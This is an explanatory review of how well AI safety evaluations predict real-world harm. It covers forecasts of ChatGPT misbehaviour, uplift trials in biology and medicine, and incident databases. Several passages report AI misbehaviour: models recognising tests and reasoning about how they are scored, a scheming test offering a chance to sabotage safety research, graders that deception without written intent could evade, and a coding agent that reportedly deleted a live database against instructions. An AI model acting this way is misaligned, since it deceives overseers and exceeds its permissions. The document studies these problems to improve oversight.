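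Correlating the forecast change with the actual change tests foresight better, because it removes differences that already existed. On the same published rates, that correlation is about 0.4, or 0.7 without the calculator behaviour. Even these figures are probably slightly too high, because both changes start from the same measured old rate, and a chance error in that rate makes them agree more than they should. The simulation does seem to pick up some real changes, but the 0.91 figure doesn't measure how well it does so.

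The simulation did better against the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues converted scores on these prompts into rate forecasts by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models, and the simulation beat these forecasts on six of nine behaviours ($p = 0.047$). The p-value was 0.006 before they fixed an error that made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. They found the error after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

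### Where the large errors came from

The calculator behaviour was the worst miss, by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{\text{rate on old conversations}}{\text{rate on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on new conversations}}{\text{actual}},$$

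where the two rates on the right that aren't "actual" both come from simulation. The first factor reflects a change in what users asked. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the live product, such as a browser tool that works differently.

The second factor caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live product. They suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 replays its own conversations.

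The improved simulation differed so much from the old one that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release with blind forecasts and a published comparison. A median error of 1.2 on replayed conversations shows that the simulator is accurate, which is necessary for good forecasts, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts match behaviour after release.

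The OpenAI card also forecasts the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship that summer. It predicts about as much disallowed content as before, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and harmful mental-health replies falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes passed the statistical test, which was lenient enough to flag, on average, one in ten behaviours that had not changed.

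There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It found the calculator behaviour in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but the researchers already knew about the problem when they ran the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. One success, on a fairly common behaviour, is weak evidence that the audit will find other unexpected behaviours.

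### From graded replies to the wider world

The rates don't account for harm, so an invented fact in a pub quiz counts the same as an invented drug dose. OpenAI also points out that its launch forecasts for GPT-5.4 cover only the model, not the company's other safeguards, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and the measured rate comparable, but it hides errors the grader makes in both samples. If the grader misses half of all harassment in each sample, a forecast of 30 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 30, even though the true rate is 60. The problem is worse for deception, because the grader often relies on the model's written reasoning to identify intent. If a model learned to deceive without writing down its intent, both the forecast and the measured rate would fall.

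The conversations also cover only some kinds of use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the model, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. They only used data from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to keep their conversations out of such a sample.

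The GPT-5.4 outcomes cover the second and third weeks after release. For earlier models, the researchers tracked misbehaviour rates week by week and found that they typically varied more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the instructions that accompany every conversation. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on a model's settings and users as well as the model itself, so a forecast for March may be wrong by June even if the model has not changed.

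The study covers four closely related models from one company, so it could not have revealed much about training compute even if it had included compute. It also does not test the kind of capability evaluation that compute thresholds trigger, because none of the 20 behaviours measures how well a model can attack a network or plan the production of a pathogen. The study compares two ways of measuring what a model tends to do, and does not test whether a high capability score predicts dangerous behaviour in use. Most catastrophic failures would be too rare to show up in samples of this size.

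OpenAI also chose the behaviours, wrote the grader's instructions and held the data. Its public registration limits how far it could have adjusted the results, and it published a failed hypothesis and corrections that weakened its own case. But nobody outside the company can repeat the work on the same conversations.

### A version that outsiders can run

Independent researchers could use public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 of them. Estimates from these replies differed from the real rates of misbehaviour by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two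 models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but less accurate than a regulator choosing between two models would want.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is a good result for such old data, especially since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user and 3% consist of a single greeting. An outsider could use the forecasts to tell a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand turns from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to check a company's claim that a rate has halved.

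Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. For the 11 models with scores on both, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.973). The agreement is striking because the two tests use such different conversations, but it may arise because both pick up common faults such as poor refusals. Neither ranking was compared with what the other companies' models did in real use.

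The public data worked worst for the six behaviours involving agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Errors for these behaviours were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains almost nothing like the sessions of a coding agent, which runs hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and networks.

Forecasting an agent's behaviour takes more than private data, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A third model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could see the original conversation, the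 code and past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

A simulation can be realistic without forecasting accurately. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks but no outcomes to compare them with. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result may well be right, but it compares two models within a simulation, and showing that it predicts behaviour after release would require the rates from real use.

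### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for measuring propensity (what the model tends to do) than capability (what it can do), unless the model deliberately does badly. Similarly, a learner driver knows that the examiner is in the car, which makes little difference to whether they can park but makes the test a poor guide to whether they will speed next month.

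Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might be checking or scoring the work.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
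| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| SWE-Bench (software engineering) | 100% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |

The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from the traditional tests as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, including some in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

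Near-perfect recognition shows that a model can spot a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked or that it changed its behaviour. For example, the copy recognised almost all of the mathematics problems as tests, but metagaming was rare on them.

GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that the model was in a test of its alignment in 26.8% of the scheming transcripts, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Most of the scheming transcripts came from one test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research and had a rate of 43.68%. The rate was zero in eight of the 15 scheming tests. Awareness evidently depends heavily on the test, so an average over a set of tests mostly reflects which ones the researchers ran most often.

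Simulated conversations come much closer to real use, though the model mentioned being in a test even less often in them than in real conversations (0.007%). A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study suggests that the suspicion often arises when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less in simulations without realistic tools. If so, the model mentions tests less often in simulated conversations partly because they are less realistic.

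Awareness of being tested may make models look safer than they are. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. When told that a grader would assess the response, they complied with 13.2%, as expected if models behave better under observation. But when told that the situation was real, they complied with only 12.2%. Models may become more careful whenever a prompt stresses that the answer matters. The experiment shows that framing can shift a safety score by several percentage points, but not how much of the shift comes from models believing they are being tested.

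### Whether awareness grows with scale

If larger models recognised tests more easily, safety tests would become less trustworthy as models became more capable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that larger models do recognise tests more easily, based on 15 models from four families with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two studies from June 2026 complicate that claim.

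Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to tell test transcripts from real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people score 0.819. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to the score. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17.

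Some of the models' apparent awareness of being tested is a response to the format of the prompt. In a second set of prompts, Nayan and colleagues made some real requests look like exam questions and some test questions look like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

The claim of a smooth increase also depends on which models one compares. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared models of several sizes within the same family. He used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to measure how well that activity separated test questions from real ones. On the same kind of scale, Gemma 2's score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. The score for Alibaba's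 Qwen 2.5 rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes.

A model also can't always report what it represents internally. The smallest Llama 3.2 had the strongest internal signal of the 11 models (0.873), but when Manek asked it directly, its answers were right 50.8% of the time, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

Manek's results are evidence against a universal law, but they do not show that the 2025 trend is wrong for the models it was based on. He tested other model families, with only three sizes of Gemma and a single set of 400 questions. The 2025 study excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, possibly because the models had seen the test questions in training. Manek checked for signs of memorised questions and found none, which weakens the case for excluding them.

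None of these studies measures awareness against training compute, but the figure of 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters can be roughly converted. If developers increase parameters and training tokens in proportion, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds only about 0.035. Instruction tuning can add several times that amount, though it usually uses a tiny fraction of a model's total compute. On this evidence, a model's training compute is a poor guide to how easily it will recognise a test.

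The largest model in any of the three studies has 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. GPT-5.2 achieved near-perfect recognition on different, more obvious tests, so its results cannot extend the trend line. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can establish.

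## From model behaviour to harm to people

Most of the misbehaviour that OpenAI counted in ChatGPT conversations hurts nobody unless someone relies on it. A model's answer usually leads to injury only when a user has a motive or a vulnerability, has enough skill to act on the answer, can get the materials, and is in a setting where nobody steps in. Any safeguards also have to fail.

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in a ChatGPT response that bromide can replace it. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, eating sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the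 normal range.

The same answer would probably not have harmed a chemist who knew bromide is toxic, someone who couldn't buy sodium bromide, or someone whose doctor asked about their diet in the first week. A chatbot that asked why he wanted a substitute might also have prevented the injury.

People also ignore much of what chatbots tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of those 63 (30) had followed the advice and few (12) had checked it against another source, though these figures are rough.

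A model with a higher score may add little harm if the main obstacle is something the model doesn't provide. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Only five have the manual skill for it, and four of those five would find working instructions online anyway. A model that always gives working instructions raises the number of successes from 4 to 5. A model that gives them half the time raises it to 4.5 on average. The first model scores twice as high but leads to only 11% more successes.

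### Novices in a biology laboratory

By the summer of 2025, leading models were outperforming human experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices do laboratory work, as developers had feared because of the risk of biological weapons.

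For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received only safety training and were not told which materials to use. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

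The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial doesn't rule out that the models had an effect. So few people finished that the true ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

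There were some signs of a benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the interval includes everything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the chance of success. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which is another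 reason for caution.

In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The 27% was far too high, since only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, which suggests a true rate below about 13%. But the forecasters also expected the models to multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. They clearly underestimated how hard the work is, but may not have been wrong about how much the models help.

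Virology scores at the time gave little idea of how rarely novices would succeed. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but the requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

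The trial doesn't show whether a model with a higher virology score helps novices more than one with a lower score. Participants could switch freely between several leading models, so the researchers compared access to all of them with access to none. To test whether the score matters, they would have had to assign groups to models with different scores.

The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas someone really trying to make a weapon would have to set one up and obtain the materials. The participants' models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. On the other hand, a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, get more practice with the models, or use newer ones. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with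 later models.

### Patients with a chatbot

A trial of medical advice allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers gave the same cases to the models alone and to people using them. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. They then said what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance.

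Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report on the trial, gives these results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group did just as well at choosing what to do. It did better at identifying the condition, according to a co-author's article in Business Standard, *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

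Conversations between patients and chatbots can fail at several points. The co-author explains that users gave incomplete information, that chatbots misread details, and that participants often overlooked or forgot a correct diagnosis that the chatbot had mentioned. Moderate losses at each point can add up to a large one. Suppose users provide the important facts 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out of the answer half the time. The overall success rate is

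$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.50 \approx 0.33,$$

close to what the trial found. These three rates are invented, but they show how a model can know the answer in 95% of cases while only a third of its users end up with it.

One pair of conversations shows how much wording can matter. Two participants described symptoms of the same brain bleed. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room.

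CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be the user's. That split is debatable, because a good doctor would have asked the second participant more about the headache. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that drawing out the relevant facts has always been part of medicine. It describes a classic study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and asked about their symptoms and history. The diagnosis they reached at that point matched the one eventually accepted in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

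Neither exams nor simulated patients seem to have predicted the trial's results. The models easily pass medical licensing exams, and the co-author says they also tend to do extremely well when another model plays the patient. Unlike the simulated patients in many tests, real people often left out relevant facts, according to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*.

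Simulated users can give overly positive feedback in other fields as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on tasks involving AI agents. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Replacing the simulator with a newer model may therefore not fix the problem.

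Participants in the medical trial worked with invented symptoms, and people may describe their own more carefully. The models are also out of date. OpenAI told CNA that its current models answer health questions much better, but the co-author says studies of newer versions have found the same problems. The trial tested only three models, too few to establish whether models with higher scores lead to better decisions. Despite these limits, the trial shows that a model's own accuracy can be a very poor estimate of its users' accuracy.

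In both trials, people achieved far less than the models' scores might have suggested. A model's virology score makes it look more dangerous than it is if novices can't make good use of its knowledge, whereas its medical score makes it look safer than it is if patients can't. Evaluators therefore can't reduce every capability score by the same amount to allow for the people using the model.

### A wrong test and a test of the wrong harm

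A test is the wrong one if its result poorly predicts the outcome it is supposed to forecast. A medical exam, for example, is the wrong test of how well patients will do with a chatbot. Other tests are accurate but cover the wrong harm. Repairing a faulty eye test would help it catch drivers who can't see the road, but identifying drunk drivers would still require a breathalyser.

The two faults also require different evidence. To show that a test is wrong, researchers need scores and outcomes for the same kind of harm, as in the medical trial. To show that tests cover the wrong harm, they can compare what the tests include with the harms that occur. If a teenager uses an image generator to humiliate a classmate, that counts against the claim that cyber and biology tests cover the main ways in which AI hurts people, but not against a cyberattack evaluation, which isn't meant to predict that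 kind of harm.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded every failure that contributed to each one. It counted 301 failures in how people used the systems, mostly malicious use such as fraud with faked video, and 118 that arose in development and evaluation, such as invented facts. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Testing whether a model harms its users would not protect these people, such as someone whose face appears in a faked pornographic image.

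### The incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 1,331 incidents involving children. They gave each incident one main cause, the failure closest to the harm:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, product design or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

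Two researchers assigned these causes. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the cause was 0.67 on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between them and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. They therefore disagreed about a third as much as if they had assigned causes at random. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80.

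The broad pattern is probably more reliable than that figure suggests. The researchers had most trouble telling an unsuitable setting from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair fall in the same row of the table, so confusing them would not change the row totals. The first two rows contain 1,076 incidents, and about 440 of these would have to move to the third row before model failures became as common as the first two causes combined.

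The greater difficulty is interpreting the categories. One incident in the first row involves My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as behaviour inappropriate to the setting, but the Washington Post article they cite reports that tests revealed the problem. A developer could have run similar tests before release, so testing would not necessarily miss a "deployment" failure.

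Allowing only one cause per incident also hides failures that combine to cause harm. In 2025 an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers count this as a model failure, but add that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. Li and colleagues, who allowed several causes, describe cases where a model invented legal information and a user presented it in court without checking it. Both failures were necessary for the harm, so a single-cause count would omit one.

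Capability can also matter when harm comes from misuse. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images from ordinary photographs of female classmates. The app did what they asked, so it had no defect in the usual sense. It would have scored highly on a capability evaluation that covered this use, and the score would have correctly indicated the danger. The case is evidence against relying on tests for errors, but not against testing what people could do with a system if they misused it.

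Jiao and colleagues did not test the first half of their paper's title, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They recorded no benchmark scores and fitted no statistical model. They also did not record which company made or deployed each system, so others cannot simply add the scores to their data. Some of the incidents involve robotaxis, smart speakers or TikTok's recommendation algorithm, to which language-model benchmarks would not apply. To support the title, someone would have to show that systems with good safety scores went on to harm children, and ideally that they did so about as often as systems with poor scores.

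The study supports the narrower claim that many reported harms to children depend on age checks, consent, product design or supervision, which a test of the model alone would not examine.

### Agents that fail without an attacker

An AI agent can also do damage when nobody intends harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, and separates events that affected a real person or organisation from demonstrations that something could go wrong.

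Of the 487 records, 92 describe failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those had real consequences. But the full registry also includes robots and self-driving vehicles. Generative AI took the action itself in 336 of the records, and only 38 of those describe failures without an attacker.

Those 38 failures make up 11% of the 336 records but a much larger share of the records with real consequences. Most of the 336 are security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations that hurt nobody. Only 81 had real consequences, and adding up the registry's figures shows that 34 of those, or 42%, involved no attacker. The registry includes only events that someone made public, so the 42% isn't an estimate of how often such failures occur.

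Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security test of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. A good score may show that an agent resists this kind of attack, but an agent with a perfect score could still delete its owner's database by mistake.

The comparison was bound to find this gap, because InjecAgent was built to test attacks. The gap doesn't show that agent evaluations in general leave out accidents. OpenAI, for example, simulates its staff's coding tasks to look for misbehaviour in ordinary work. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it could benefit if agent failures looked common and existing tests looked incomplete. One person assigned or settled the registry's original labels, and a second person could see those labels when checking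 them, so the registry has no independent measure of agreement like the one for the child incidents.

InjecAgent does not test for accidents, which is easy to verify without those labels because every case contains an attacker's instruction. A test for accidents would have to give the agent ordinary work and vary its workload, permissions and chances to recover from a mistake.

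## How incidents are recorded and what the records miss

In March 2026 a caller reportedly used an AI-generated voice to pose as a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. By the end of July the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, had listed the call as Incident 1482.

Before a scam call that uses a computer-generated voice is recorded in an incident database, someone has to recognise the call as a scam and suspect that the voice is computer-generated rather than a human impersonator. A news outlet or public body has to publish an account, and an editor at the database has to find and accept it. A classifier then has to label the kind of harm and its severity.

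A few invented rates show how much can get lost on the way. If victims recognise 80% of such calls as scams and suspect AI in half of those, the press covers a tenth of the suspected cases, and editors pick up half of the stories, the share of calls that reaches the database is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.02,$$

or one in fifty. If the press then becomes twice as interested in cloned voices, the number of entries doubles with no change in the number of calls.

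### What the databases accept

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. The AI must also have helped cause the harm, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Entries record what sources allege, and the editors don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

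These rules exclude much of what evaluations measure, including wrong answers that nobody relies on, errors that occur only in tests, and demonstration attacks that hurt nobody. They would also exclude most of the misbehaviour that OpenAI counted in ChatGPT conversations.

An event counts as a near miss only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement is a near miss if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. By the same logic, an attack that a chatbot's filter blocks should leave no entry in the records.

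Entries also vary widely in size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which counts as one incident, as does a fake picture of a missing puppy that scammers sent to a couple in Florida.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor. It collects news articles from outside outlets, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It covers both incidents and hazards, which might lead to harm, and entries can include an AI-written explanation of why an event counts as one or the other. In September 2026 the list included a warning about AI from China's minister of state security and a story about AI agents in simulated environments. The AI Incident Database would probably not have accepted either as an incident, because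 neither headline describes harm to anyone.

The OECD monitor's total is about ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but it isn't stable. Its page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September. The number of past incidents can't fall, so the difference must come from how the monitor collects or displays them, and a change of a few hundred in the total is weak evidence of a change in actual incidents.

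A third collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Judging by its name, its scope is probably wider than that of the other two, since a dispute over an ordinary algorithm could qualify. A search in October 2026 found neither a current total number of entries nor entry rules detailed enough to compare.

The AI Incident Database has the clearest record of growth. It held over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,200 in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1618, as Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports. Together with three earlier roundups, by Atherton (November 2025), Atherton (February 2026) and Atherton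 (May 2026), this gives a year of quarterly figures:

| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

The apparent sudden rise in harm in the last quarter is partly due to editors adding older incidents. At least 47 of the 148 events happened before 2026. At least 15 of the quarter's entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press.

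The OECD observes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. The share is no better a measure of danger than the amount of coverage, because it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

### What reaches the news, and when

Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Some of this bias dates from the beginnings of the AI Incident Database, when, according to its own history, contributors searched Google for related events and opened promising links from the first three pages of results.

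Public attention may also directly affect how many incidents are recorded. Abraham and colleagues compared 296 deepfake incidents with Google searches for the word "deepfake". After they controlled for time and the availability of deepfake tools, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the p-value was 0.12, so this could be chance. The database can also influence public attention. A post on its blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

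Incidents can also be reported late. For self-driving cars, the mean delay between an event and a report was 170 days. The median of the fitted delay curve was only about 17 days, so a few very late reports must account for most of the mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days.

A model released last month will therefore look safer than one released two years ago, even if both cause harm at the same rate. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed count by the share of reports that usually arrive within the time elapsed:

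$$\text{estimated incidents} = \frac{\text{incidents reported so far}}{\text{share usually reported by now}}.$$

If 6 reports have arrived and 40% normally arrive by this point, the estimated total is 15. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues multiply the most recent month's count by up to five, so one extra news story can add five incidents to the estimate.

Editors also add a delay. Atherton notes that several notable late-July events involving AI agents missed the cut-off for his summer roundup, although they were in the database by the time he published it.

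### Sorting the entries

Comparing incidents with evaluations also requires knowing the type and severity of harm in each incident. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to label the database's entries. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently labelled ten incidents, agreed on joint labels, and compared them with those from eight models.

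The experts often disagreed about severity. MIT measured their agreement using weighted kappa and got 0.31, which it describes as only "fair". Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models matched or beat the experts' score, but that score is a low standard.

The models did worse on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight scored below chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as the experts on all five sets of labels. But MIT had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so this is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other 1,600 or so. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

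A severity label can also measure something different from what its name suggests. Abraham and colleagues used a severity label already in the database for 75 incidents with self-driving and driver-assisted cars. The label came from a scheme for rating the impact on national security. It was "negligible" or "minor" for 72 of the incidents and "severe" for none, although people had died in at least two.

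### A check against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare way to check how well a database built on news coverage tracks what happened. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must report their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. Their paper criticizes the database, though one of them, Sean McGregor, is also an author of its guide.

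The researchers say they compared 85 months of data, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. In that time the database recorded up to four vehicle incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The collision reports therefore account for only about 1.5% of the variation in the database's monthly count.

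Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and even that was not statistically significant.

Some of the weakness comes simply from small numbers. Even if every collision had the same chance $p$ of entering the database, the expected correlation would be only about

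$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{pV}{pV+(1-p)M}},$$

where $M$ is the average number of collisions a month and $V$ is their variance. With round numbers that roughly fit the study (ten collisions a month, a standard deviation of five, and an 8% chance of entry), this gives 0.42. A perfectly fair sample would thus have scored far below 1. But the statistical uncertainty around 0.123 reaches only to about 0.33, so the database does seem to have done worse than a fair sample would.

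The two sources also cover different events. The database takes incidents from anywhere, including some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and one in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards a wildfire. The compulsory reports cover only autonomous test vehicles in California. So news coverage could be a better guide to Californian collisions than the figure of 0.123 implies.

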